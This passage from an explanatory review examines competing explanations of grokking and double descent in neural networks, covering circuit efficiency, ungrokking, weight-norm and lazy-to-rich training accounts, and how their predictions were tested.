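Quintin Pope, who reviews research on AI alignment, found the paper dubious. He objected that "learned at different speeds" doesn't explain why models learn some patterns faster than others, or what determines whether memorising or generalising is easier in a given domain. He compared this to saying that bricks fall because it is in their nature to move towards the ground.

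Pope also had a simpler explanation for model-wise grokking. Larger networks generally learn faster and generalise better than smaller ones given the same number of steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network of width w needs 4 million/w steps to memorise the training set and 40 million/w to generalise. After 400,000 steps, networks narrower than 10 haven't memorised it, those between 10 and 100 have memorised it but don't generalise, and those wider than 100 do both. A plot against width would show model-wise grokking, and this derivation doesn't use double descent.

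One of the paper's authors replied that Pope's explanation seemed right and that nothing in the paper contradicted it. On the point about bricks, the author said that the framing lets people treat grokking and double descent as the same thing, much as one statement about all falling objects can replace separate ones about bricks and rocks.

Generality of this kind can be progress. "Objects fall" covers more than "bricks fall and rocks fall", because it also applies to a pear that nobody has dropped. By Friedman's count, one law has replaced many. People can use this law to predict that the pear will fall because they can recognise it as an object before they drop it. But researchers usually have to wait until a network's test accuracy rises to learn that it contains a slow, preferred pattern that generalises well, and by then it is too late to use the general statement to predict the rise.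 The zero rule avoids this problem because anyone can count a network's correct answers to divisions of zero without waiting to see the rest of the curve.

The link therefore passes the third check narrowly, thanks to the zero rule. Model-wise grokking counts for less. The second claim led researchers to this new result, but they could have derived it from grokking and a known fact about large networks. Pope's objection is fair about the S-curves, which restate the delay, but too harsh on the paper as a whole.

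The second claim also lacks a bridge statement like the one in the invented example, where doubling the width has the same effect as doubling the number of steps. Davies and colleagues deliberately did not commit to a common measure of size and time. Jeffares and colleagues have since found a candidate, the effective number of parameters. In two grokking experiments, the count for training inputs and the count for test inputs diverged as the networks kept improving after fitting the training data perfectly. The two counts also diverged in their double descent experiment as the networks grew wider. The two late improvements therefore share a measurable feature, although this does not identify what causes either of them.

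### What sets the speeds

Researchers had already answered Pope's question for epoch-wise double descent in simple models. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, analysed linear regression with many more examples than features. A feature with variance u and true weight θ adds approximately

u·θ²·(1 − ηu)^(2t) + (σ²/n)·(1 − (1 − ηu)^t)²

to the test error after t steps, where η is the learning rate, σ² the variance of the noise and n the number of examples. The first term is the part of the signal that the model has yet to learn, and it shrinks. The second is the noise it has fitted, and it grows. Their sum is U-shaped, and the larger the product ηu, the sooner it reaches its lowest point.

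In one of Heckel and Yilmaz's examples, the learning rate is 0.05 and the two features have variances of 1 and 0.0225, so the first feature is learned about 44 times as fast as the second. Each feature contributes a U-shaped error curve. The two curves reach their lowest points at very different times and add up to a double descent. Raising the learning rate for the slow feature until the low points coincide removes the double descent and lowers the best achievable error. Heckel and Yilmaz got the same result in two image-recognition networks by adjusting the learning rate of each layer. In *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021) derived the whole error curve for a similar linear model from the strengths of its features. In these models, the claim that features are learned at different speeds rests on a law whose inputs can be known before training starts.

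It is less clear whether grokking has the same cause. Davies and colleagues cite one intervention that seems to work on both grokking and double descent. Another team had made small networks generalise sooner in a grokking task by raising the learning rate of the first layer relative to those of later layers, much as Heckel and Yilmaz had done for double descent.

Weight decay, however, has opposite effects on the two phenomena. It speeds up grokking, but when Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on photographs with some wrong labels, moderate weight decay stopped the network from learning the slow features, so the second descent did not occur. Davies and colleagues noticed the conflict and speculated that in grokking weight decay mainly hinders memorisation. That may be true, but until somebody tests it separately, it is the kind of repair to a theory that Popper distrusted.

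Grokking and double descent also differ in whether they need noise. Networks grok on arithmetic tables that contain no errors, but Stephenson and Lee (2021) found in *When and how epochwise double descent happens* that epoch-wise double descent requires a minimum amount of noise in the data.

Heckel and Yilmaz also give a reason to doubt the second claim. As a model grows, the variance of its predictions typically rises and then falls, which accounts for the peak in the error. As they trained an image-recognition network for longer, the variance only rose. If model size and training time were interchangeable, it should have eventually fallen.

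### Four regimes and a third puzzle

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, replaced the adjustable S-curves with two measurable quantities. The first is a critical dataset size, above which a general solution needs a smaller weight norm than memorising does. It comes from the theory of circuit efficiency, which makes the speeds, the generalisation and the preference in Davies's model measurable. They added a second quantity, each network's memorisation capacity, which is the number of randomly labelled examples it can learn. On addition modulo 113, larger networks had a higher capacity and a lower critical size. For example, networks with a hidden width of 64 generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while those with a width of 32 needed 4,000.

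These two quantities divide training runs into four regimes:

| Size of the training set | Name of the regime | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Above capacity | Progression | Memorises some examples, then partly generalises |
| Below capacity and well below the critical size | Ungrokking | Memorises everything and never generalises |
| Below capacity and near the critical size | Semi-grokking | Memorises everything, then partly generalises |
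| Below capacity and above the critical size | Grokking | Memorises everything, then generalises |

If the training set is small, widening the network takes it through all four regimes in this order, and test accuracy rises, falls and rises again. If the training set is large, widening takes the network straight from progression to grokking, and test accuracy only rises. Huang and colleagues tested this with four training set sizes. With 2,600 examples, networks with hidden widths from 24 to 40 got no test questions right, although both narrower and wider ones got some. With 3,000, test accuracy had a smaller dip between widths of 28 and 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000 it had none.

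They also predicted that a harder task would raise the critical size and so deepen the dip. When they changed the task to (a + b)² modulo 113 and kept 3,000 examples, accuracy fell to zero at a width of 24, which had not happened with plain addition. Both results could easily have turned out differently, so the link passes the third check more comfortably here than in Davies's version. The relation between the two puzzles is also more definite, because double descent across model sizes is explained as a passage through several regimes, the last of which is grokking.

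It is doubtful, though, that this is the double descent seen elsewhere. In linear regression, the second descent needs no penalty on the weights, and the best penalty removes the peak. In Huang's account, accuracy rises a second time because weight decay favors a smaller norm. Two different mechanisms may well produce curves of the same shape. Huang and colleagues say that they studied only algorithmic tasks. They also saw model-wise grokking, but describe Davies's equivalence of size and time as still unverified.

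Huang and colleagues' extension to emergent abilities is weaker. They mixed 3,000 addition problems with between 3,000 and 6,000 subtraction problems that had random answers, which a network can only memorise. Accuracy on addition then stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times as large as the ones that had managed addition alone. They suggest that pretraining a language model is similar, because it mixes facts to memorise with skills to generalise. They think a network generalises once it has parameters to spare after memorising. If so, more random problems should require a larger network, yet the amount of random data made little difference. The network sizes they tested may have been too far apart to show a difference. Either way, they created one sudden ability artificially and did not show that any ability of a real language model arose this way.

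### Measuring the two speeds

A better answer to Pope would measure the fast and slow processes independently of the curves they are supposed to explain. Such a test can easily become circular. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) report that generalisation in grokking starts at the same time as the second descent in test error. But they took both from the same training runs, and test error almost has to drop when the network begins to get test questions right. Only their third measure, how much information a hidden layer retains about the input, is independent of test performance.

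Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, went further by dividing the network in two. The encoder, every layer but the last, turns an input into a list of numbers called its representation, and the readout, the last layer, turns that into an answer. They propose that grokking occurs when the readout adapts to the training examples faster than the encoder learns useful representations.

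To assess the encoder, they projected its representations onto random spaces of decreasing dimension and estimated the smallest number of dimensions that kept the classes separable about half the time. A lower number means better organised representations. In three algorithmic tasks, this number fell throughout training. Depending on the task and the network, roughly 20 to 80 per cent of the fall on training examples, and 5 to 50 per cent on test examples, came before test accuracy began to rise. The encoder was therefore learning slowly during the plateau, which contradicts the strict view that networks learn no new features until they grok.

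For the readout, they measured how closely the representations matched the correct labels. During the plateau, the match was much better on training examples than on test examples, and the gap closed as the networks grokked. But this measure too depends only on the encoder's representations, so it indicates how fast a new readout would learn from them, not what the actual readout is doing. Chou and colleagues therefore separated the two speeds less cleanly than their terms suggest. They have partly met Pope's objection, because "slow" now refers to a particular part of the network and a number anyone can compute, but they have not explained why the encoder is slower.

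Their method also identifies a case that may not belong with the others. *Omnigrok* (2022) had reported grokking on the handwritten digits of MNIST. When Chou and colleagues repeated that experiment, the representations got worse during the plateau, as measured by the falling accuracy of a new readout trained on them. Both the delay and the deterioration vanished under a more usual training recipe, and they concluded that the original recipe had created the effect.

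But the comparison changed three things at once. The original recipe multiplied the starting weights by six and used 1,000 images for 200,000 epochs, while the control used normal starting weights and 10,000 images for 1,000 epochs, so we can't tell which change mattered. The MNIST case also isn't special just because grokking vanishes under another recipe. Chou and colleagues removed grokking from modular addition too, by changing the initial scale of the network's outputs and the size of the training set. The evidence that the MNIST case is different comes from its worsening representations.

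The same measurements undermine the claim that grokking and double descent are one phenomenon. Chou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on photographs, some with wrong labels, and got epoch-wise double descent. The representations deteriorated while test accuracy was falling, whereas in the arithmetic tasks they improved during the plateau. When accuracy recovered, the representations matched the wrong labels more closely than the right ones. But Davies's first claim implies that a slow pattern that generalises well should have been taking over then.

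### Whether the mathematics differs

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, argue that the two delays follow different laws. In a simple linear model, they say, epoch-wise double descent is a saddle-node bifurcation. This happens when a resting point of a system disappears as some setting passes a threshold. Just past the threshold, the system lingers near the old resting point for a time proportional to

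1/√(distance from the threshold)

so being a hundred times closer makes the delay ten times longer.

For grokking, researchers held a network's weight norm fixed throughout training. The time to generalise grew roughly as e^(7.5·ρ), where ρ is the norm divided by its usual value at the moment of grokking. Holding the norm 15 per cent above that value raised the typical delay from about 4,100 steps to 13,400.

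Early in the paper, Truong and colleagues place grokking and double descent in different universality classes, meaning that the two do not share the kind of exponent that liquids and certain magnets share near their critical temperatures. In the discussion they claim only that the mechanisms differ, because they had tested a small range of task sizes. The weaker claim is wise, since the two formulas describe responses to different quantities. One is the distance from a threshold in a linear model, and the other is a norm that the experimenters held fixed. A fair comparison would vary the same quantity in both. If the laws still differed, that would rule out shared mathematics, but the two phenomena could still share a cause, just as the same virus causes chickenpox and shingles.

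## Look for a prediction nobody had made, as with competing circuits in grokking

Davies and colleagues could reproduce any grokking curve by choosing when the slow pattern takes over, but only after seeing the curve. A stronger explanation would let us predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run. One account of grokking has done this, building on the original experiment and on what researchers later found inside a network that had grokked.

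### The original experiment

Power and colleagues got their most striking result on division modulo 97. They trained a small transformer, with about 400,000 parameters, on half of the possible divisions. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations they appeared in. It answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000. Test accuracy came close to 100 per cent only after nearly a million steps.

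The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. In another task, the network had to combine rearrangements of five objects. When the training set contained 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent, while the time to fit the training set hardly changed. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. With much larger training sets, test accuracy closely followed training accuracy.

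Power's team also compared training methods and found that weight decay helped most, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives. But the team used no weight decay in the million-step run, because they wanted to show how late generalisation can come. That run is hard to account for with any explanation that relies on weight decay.

"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" includes a plot of the weights of a network that had learned modular addition. The numbers are arranged in a ring, with each step around it adding 8. The paper does not explain what the network did with the ring.

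### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did work it out. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, a common task in grokking research. The training set contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. With weight decay, the network generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

They found that the network turns each number into an angle. For a modulus p, the number a becomes the angle w·a, where

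w = 2πk/p

and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and going past a full circle takes care of the wrapping round. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them in the way that school trigonometry prescribes:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score, known as a logit, which is proportional to

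cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This is at its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, each unit is worth 72 degrees. The number 3 becomes 216 degrees, with a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of −0.588, and 4 becomes 288 degrees, with a cosine of 0.309 and a sine of −0.951. The first two formulas give the sum a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of 0.588. Those belong to 144 degrees, which is the angle for 2. The scores are:

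| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but only by a margin of 0.69. Adding the second raises it to 2.5. With a modulus of 113, the extra frequencies matter much more. At k = 14, an answer wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at k = 35 it scores −0.990. The network that Nanda's team studied in most detail used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

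A description this neat could be a pattern that the researchers read into the weights, so they tested it by deleting frequencies from the network's scores. Without the five key frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they kept those five and deleted everything else, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly harming performance. Four networks trained from other seeds used the same method, each with its own three or four key frequencies. For this one small network, Nanda's team came close to describing the kind of mechanism Craver asks for.

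### What happened during the plateau

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could go back through the training run and look for it, using two progress measures they defined. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores, and it falls as the general method takes shape, even if memorised answers still dominate the full scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training set when the key frequencies are removed. Removing them hardly affects memorised answers, so a rise in excluded loss means the network has come to depend on the general method.

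| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network was moving from memorising answers to computing them, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test performance jumped afterwards, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers.

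A made-up example shows why the cleanup matters. Suppose the network is given a question that was not in its training data. The general circuit gives the right answer a logit of 8, but the memorising circuit gives a wrong answer a logit of 12, so the network gets the question wrong. If the cleanup shrinks the 12 to 7, the network gets it right, although the general circuit has not improved.

The drop in test loss is therefore real, but it is a poor guide to when the network learned to add. This resembles the argument that scoring creates emergent abilities, but Nanda's team found their finer measure by reverse-engineering the network rather than by scoring its answers more leniently.

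The measures work better for looking back than for looking ahead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. To avoid having to know the key frequencies, Nanda's team suggested computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest. But someone still has to know that the network will use frequencies. The team also couldn't calculate when the jump would come. All five of their main networks had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times in each.

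Nanda later reviewed the paper and the post that preceded it, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. He was very proud of the work but thought people often overrated it. In his view, its main impact was to prove that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network at all.

### Why a network would change its method

The progress measures show one circuit replacing another, but they don't explain why a network that already answers every training question correctly would change how it does so. Varma, Shah and colleagues proposed a reason in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023).

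Training does not stop at perfect accuracy, because the loss also depends on how large the correct logit is. Suppose that the right answer has a logit of L and the other 112 answers have logits of 0. The loss is then

log(1 + 112·e^(−L))

which is about 0.005 for L = 10 and 0.0000002 for L = 20. The answer is right in both cases, but gradient descent can still lower the loss by making the logits bigger, which usually means making the weights bigger. Weight decay pulls the other way. Where the two balance, the network does best with a circuit that produces large logits from small weights.

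Varma's team call this property efficiency, which is roughly the size of the logits a circuit produces per unit of weight norm. This ratio changes as a circuit grows, so to compare circuits precisely, they ask how large a norm each one needs to produce the same logits. The circuit that needs the smaller norm is more efficient.

They argue that grokking follows from three conditions:

1. The task allows both a memorising circuit and a general one. Both fit the training set, but only the general one works on the test set.
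2. The general circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the general circuit more slowly.

The network memorises first because that is quicker. As the general circuit develops, training can lower the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one.

To check that the conditions are sufficient, they simulated two fixed tables of answers, one right on the test set and one wrong, and let gradient descent adjust only the strength of each. When all the conditions held, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When they made the correct table less efficient, test loss stayed high. When the simulation learned both tables at the same speed, the delay disappeared. This shows that the reasoning is consistent, but the researchers set the efficiencies and speeds by hand, so it is not evidence that real networks work this way.

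### The critical dataset size

The general circuit should be more efficient because of how the two circuits respond to new training examples. A circuit that really adds already gets every new sum right, so it doesn't have to change when one is added to the training set, and its efficiency should be the same for 3,000 examples as for 10,000. A memorising circuit gets nearly every new example wrong and has to change to include it. The change can't make it more efficient on average, because training would already have found the more efficient circuit. So memorising should become less efficient as the training set grows.

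With only a handful of examples, however, memorising should need a very small norm. Somewhere in between there should be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Suppose, with invented figures, that memorising D examples to a certain level of confidence takes a norm of √D, while the general circuit always takes 30. The two are then equally efficient at 900 examples. Memorising is more efficient at 400 examples, where it needs a norm of only 20, but less efficient at 2,500, where it needs 50.

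Changing the strength of weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same number. In the invented example, the squared norms at the critical size are both 900, so if the weight decay doubles, both penalties double and stay equal. The critical size therefore shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, although stronger weight decay may get the network to its final state sooner.

This explanation doesn't depend on the details of a grokking curve, and it predicts the outcome of training runs that, as far as Varma's team knew, nobody had tried. If a network groks on a large training set and training then continues on a subset below the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising, so the network should go back to memorising and lose its ability to generalise. Varma's team called this ungrokking.

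### The four predictions

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, mainly with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113.

They first measured efficiency. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. To get networks that used only the general circuit, they trained others on large sets of correct sums and kept the runs in which over 95 per cent of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric method. They then compared the norms that networks needed to produce equal logits. The norm rose with the size of the training set for memorising networks but stayed flat for general ones, as predicted. However, the results varied a great deal with the random seed, and the most efficient memorising circuits were more efficient than the general ones. The critical size therefore differs from network to network.

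To test for ungrokking, they trained networks on all 12,769 sums and then continued training on subsets, so the networks never saw a new example or a changed label. On small enough subsets, test accuracy fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. Final test accuracy dropped steeply over a narrow range of subset sizes, as the theory implied, though networks trained on subsets of intermediate size ended with middling accuracy. Ungrokking also appeared in many of the other arithmetic and rearrangement tasks they tried.

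They also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy after ungrokking. The curves for different strengths almost coincided for addition and most of the other tasks.

The last prediction was semi-grokking, in which a network trained from scratch near the critical size moves late in training from poor test accuracy to middling accuracy. The theory allowed this but did not require it. In their simplified model, a circuit with strength s needs a norm of

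s^(1/κ)·P

where P is the norm it needs at a strength of 1, and κ measures how fast its output grows as its weights grow. (In a simple network with κ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ.) The weight penalty depends on the sum of the squared norms. If κ is 2 or more, the cheapest arrangement gives all the strength to the more efficient circuit. If κ is less than 2, the cheapest is a mixture in which each circuit's strength is proportional to

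P^(−2κ/(2 − κ))

In their simulation of grokking, κ was 1.2, and P was 1 for the general circuit and 2 for the memorising one. The formula therefore makes the general circuit eight times as strong (2³). At the critical size, where the two values of P are equal, the circuits would be equally strong and test accuracy might be middling. But with κ above 2, one circuit would take over and there would be no semi-grokking. The theory did not determine which case applies to a transformer. If anything, reading κ literally as the number of layers suggests that one circuit should take over, because even the shortest path through a transformer passes through two sets of weights.

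Varma's team trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least 6 of the 200 runs showed clear semi-grokking at the end, including one with a test accuracy of 83 per cent. Many others stayed at a middling test accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully. One network with 1,532 training examples stayed at about 55 per cent for 10 million epochs before reaching 100. The team suspect that such networks develop a series of general circuits, each more efficient and slower to learn than the last, but they have not confirmed this.

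*Understanding AI from the Inside* credits the theory with confirmed predictions of both ungrokking and semi-grokking. That is fair for ungrokking, but the theory only raised semi-grokking as a possibility. If semi-grokking had not occurred, we would have learned something about κ without refuting the theory.

### What made the theory able to fail

Most of the ideas behind the prediction already existed. Davies and colleagues had described a slowly learned pattern that generalises and that training prefers. In an appendix to their paper, Nanda's team had argued that memorising gets more complex as the training set grows while the general solution does not, so the two complexities must cross at some point. But neither group explained how to measure the preference or the complexity before seeing the result.

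Efficiency replaces this preference with a quantity researchers can measure in separate networks, including networks trained on random labels, where there is nothing to generalise. Varma's team also asked what happens on the other side of the crossing, which led them to an experiment whose outcome they did not know. In Kitcher's terms, they made the pattern of argument stringent by restricting what may fill the blank marked "preferred".

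The prediction about weight decay was especially risky because an existing guess implied the opposite. With a modulus of 53, Nanda's team had found that networks never generalised at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. They speculated that with so few sums to memorise, training favours the general solution only if weight decay is stronger. In Varma's theory, stronger weight decay can speed up the switch between circuits but doesn't determine which one the network ends up using. The results on ungrokking support Varma's theory. The networks with a modulus of 53 may only have needed more training at a weight decay of 1, though nobody has shown this.

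In a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI alignment research, Varma argued that ungrokking is more than catastrophic forgetting, the well-known tendency of networks to lose old skills when they learn new material. In ungrokking there is no new material, since the network continues to train on examples it already answers correctly. Catastrophic forgetting also gives no reason to expect a steep drop at a particular dataset size. Varma added that ungrokking is hard to reconcile with two other accounts of grokking. One says that a network groks when it finds a good representation of the numbers, and the other says that it wanders at random until it finds the general solution. Neither gives an obvious reason why the network would lose what it had found when some examples are removed.

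In the interview, Varma first said that his team could predict the dataset size at which ungrokking occurs. When Filan questioned this, Varma agreed that the theory gives no number. It implies that there is a steep drop at a dataset size that doesn't depend on weight decay, but researchers have to find that size by experiment. This is less specific than Le Verrier's prediction of where astronomers would find Neptune.

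The critical size is also less well defined than the theory suggests. Some networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached about 70 per cent test accuracy. Networks that had already grokked fell to the same accuracy only when the training set shrank to between 800 and 1,000 examples. If relative efficiency alone determined the outcome, the starting point would not matter. Varma's team concede in an appendix that the critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

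The theory also simplifies by giving the two circuits separate weights and letting them interact only when the network adds their logits. Varma called this "completely unrealistic" in the interview. In real networks, the circuits share many large weights, far more than they would by chance. The simplified theory implies that test accuracy jumps from 0 to 100 per cent when the general circuit's logits overtake the other circuit's. In practice, accuracy passes through intermediate values because the general circuit's confidence varies from sum to sum.

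### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues consider their explanation's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation. Grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in the million-step run, but it is slower and often much harder to achieve. In experiments by Nanda's team, networks trained on modular addition without weight decay or any similar pressure did not grok, and the general circuit showed no sign of forming. Some networks did grok when the team replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

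Varma's team suggest that something else, perhaps gradient descent itself, also favours efficient circuits and adds to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why grokking slows down as weight decay gets weaker but doesn't always vanish. They conclude that their explanation is incomplete rather than wrong. On its own, this is the kind of move Popper warned about for saving a theory, since an unspecified influence could account for almost any exception.

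Filan proposed a way to test it. Find a case of grokking that does not depend on weight decay, then continue training on subsets of different sizes. If some other kind of efficiency is at work, there should again be a critical size below which the network ungroks. Varma agreed that the theory predicts this. A network that kept generalising on even the smallest subsets would count against extending the theory in this way, while leaving the results with weight decay intact. (Whether the norm really causes the delay even when weight decay is present is a separate question, and answering it takes interventions on the norm itself.)

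### Why the general circuit is slow

The theory also assumes that networks learn the general circuit more slowly, without explaining why. In the simulation, the strength of each circuit is the product of two numbers, and gradient descent changes each number in proportion to the other. Varma's team started one of these numbers at 0.005 for the general circuit and at 1 for the memorising circuit, which guaranteed that the general circuit would start slowly.

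This device comes from a blog post by Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris, which gives a reason for it. A network can memorise one example at a time, and each memorised example lowers the loss by itself. A circuit for modular addition needs several parts, and computing sines and cosines is of little use until another part combines them. While every part is weak, improving any one of them hardly lowers the loss, so the gradients are small. As the parts grow, each makes the others more useful, and learning accelerates. This explanation is plausible, but it would apply to any circuit made of several parts, and it doesn't predict how long the delay will be.

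Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the two speeds instead of assuming them. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the divisions modulo a prime number, and timed how long each size took to reach 99 per cent accuracy on unseen divisions. They compared this with the time a network of the same size took to fit equally many random examples, which it can only memorise.

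In Song and Ye's experiments, networks well above the size needed to memorise the training set still generalised with no delay. Song and Ye estimated that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorising the training half of the table for 113 should take about 55,000 parameters. On a simpler theory, in which grokking depends on storage, one might expect it to begin at about that size, because a network that cannot memorise its training set cannot grok.

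The speeds account for this better. Memorising time depended on f, the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

memorising time ≈ 12·e^(11.1·f) epochs

A network takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise the data when they would fill half its capacity (f = 1/2). Doubling the network's size cuts f to a quarter and the memorisation time to about 190 epochs. The time to generalise fell by only slightly more than half with each doubling. Small networks therefore generalise faster than they memorise, so they show no delay. As networks grow, memorising becomes the faster process and grokking begins.

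Song and Ye tested this on ten primes from 97 to 139. They defined the start of grokking as the smallest network size at which all ten seeds showed a delay. This size had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which the two times crossed. But grokking began in networks about a third smaller than the crossing implied, probably because real divisions are easier to fit than random examples. Networks would therefore have fit the training set sooner than expected from the random examples.

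The comparison is also only partly independent, because the time to generalise comes from the same task as the delay it is supposed to explain. Only the memorising time comes from separate runs, so the correlation mainly tests whether memorising random examples is a good stand-in for memorising real ones.

Song and Ye also tested a bolder prediction that went beyond the data. As the prime grows, the random examples take up more capacity, which slows memorising. They extended the formulas for the two times and calculated that the times would stop crossing at a prime of about 168, with a range of 149 to 193. For larger primes, no network of any size should grok consistently. They then trained networks on larger primes and found five cases of consistent grokking past the predicted limit, at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199 among the sizes they tried.

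The general trend was already known. Nanda's team had reported that networks trained on 30 per cent of the sums with a modulus of 401 generalised at once, whatever strength of weight decay the team tried. But an approximate limit calculated from smaller primes is more than Varma's theory offered. The result still depends on what counts as consistent. With a modulus of 199, 30 of the 190 runs showed some delay, but no size showed a delay with all ten seeds.

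The formulas need new constants whenever the training method or the task changes, and the experiments on deeper networks and different starting scales were inconclusive. Song and Ye also tried to derive the formulas from simplified models of learning. They found a possible explanation for the memorising formula, but could not reproduce how the time to generalise depends on the prime and the size of the network. They therefore cannot yet explain why the general circuit is as slow as they measured.

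## Change the supposed cause and compare rival explanations of grokking

Circuit efficiency explains which solution a network ends up with better than it explains how long the network takes to get there, and it relies on weight decay. Other researchers trace the delay to a weight norm that starts too large, to features that stay fixed early in training, to a change in the kind of solution that training favours, or to rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Each of these four supposed causes can produce a grokking curve. To choose between them, researchers have to change one while holding the others fixed, which is difficult because most changes to a network affect several of them.

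### A norm that starts too large

In *Omnigrok*, Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark attribute the delay to the weight norm. They trained networks at different fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and compared the final losses. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero at large ones, while test loss was lowest at an intermediate norm and higher on either side. A network that starts above this intermediate norm soon finds nearby weights that fit the training set. After that, the training loss is almost flat, and the network generalises only when weight decay has reduced its norm.

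This picture gives a formula for the delay. If weight decay shrinks the norm by a small fraction λ at every step, a network that starts at norm w₀ reaches the best norm w_c after about

ln(w₀/w_c) / λ

steps. With λ = 0.001 and a starting norm twice the best one, that is 693 steps. Halving λ doubles the wait, and so does starting at four times the best norm.

The team tested this on a small network trained to reproduce another network's outputs. When its starting weights were half the usual size, it generalised quickly at every strength of weight decay. At twice the usual size, it never generalised without weight decay. With weight decay, it did generalise, in a time inversely proportional to the decay's strength, while the time to fit the training set stayed the same. Networks that classified film reviews or predicted the properties of molecules also grokked, though less dramatically, when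 the team gave them little data and starting weights three to six times the usual size. The molecule network did so without weight decay, so the team inferred that something else was regularising it.

Modular arithmetic is different because networks grok on it from ordinary starting weights. The team proposes that a network with a good representation of the numbers works best at a smaller weight norm than one with a bad representation, so an ordinary starting norm is too large for the solution that generalises. Their most direct evidence is that holding the norm at a small value throughout training almost eliminated the delay.

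Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, found a gap in this account. In many networks, multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies all the logits by a common factor, so the highest logit stays highest. The same sets of answers are therefore possible for such a network at every norm, so the norm can matter only by affecting how training proceeds.

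### Features that change late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed what the norm might be affecting. If training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values w₀, the output is approximately

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀)·(w − w₀)

where ∇f(w₀) lists how strongly each weight affects the output at the start. These sensitivities act as fixed features, and training only decides how much of each to use. Researchers call this lazy training. In rich training, the weights move far enough for the features themselves to change. Kumar's team think that networks grok when they first fit the training set lazily, with features that don't suit the task, and learn better ones later.

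Multiplying a network's output by a large constant α makes training lazier, meaning that a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the training set, so the features hardly change. This method doesn't change the starting norm of the weights. In the transformer that Nanda's team had studied, larger values of α lengthened the delay before generalization, and setting α to 0.15 almost removed it. Lowering α also removed grokking from the MNIST experiment in *Omnigrok*.

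The team even produced grokking by changing only the labels. They gave a network random inputs and took the labels from patterns that its starting features could express easily, with difficulty or hardly at all. The network generalised at once on the first kind, late on the second and never on the third. *Position* (2025) adds that enlarging the targets or shrinking the inputs also removes the delay, and describes grokking as a special case of bad network initialisation.

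The hardest result for the norm account to explain comes from a network with one hidden layer that learned addition modulo 23. Kumar and colleagues trained it with plain gradient descent, a squared-error loss and no weight decay. It grokked while its norm rose, so grokking does not require a falling norm.

### From one bias to another

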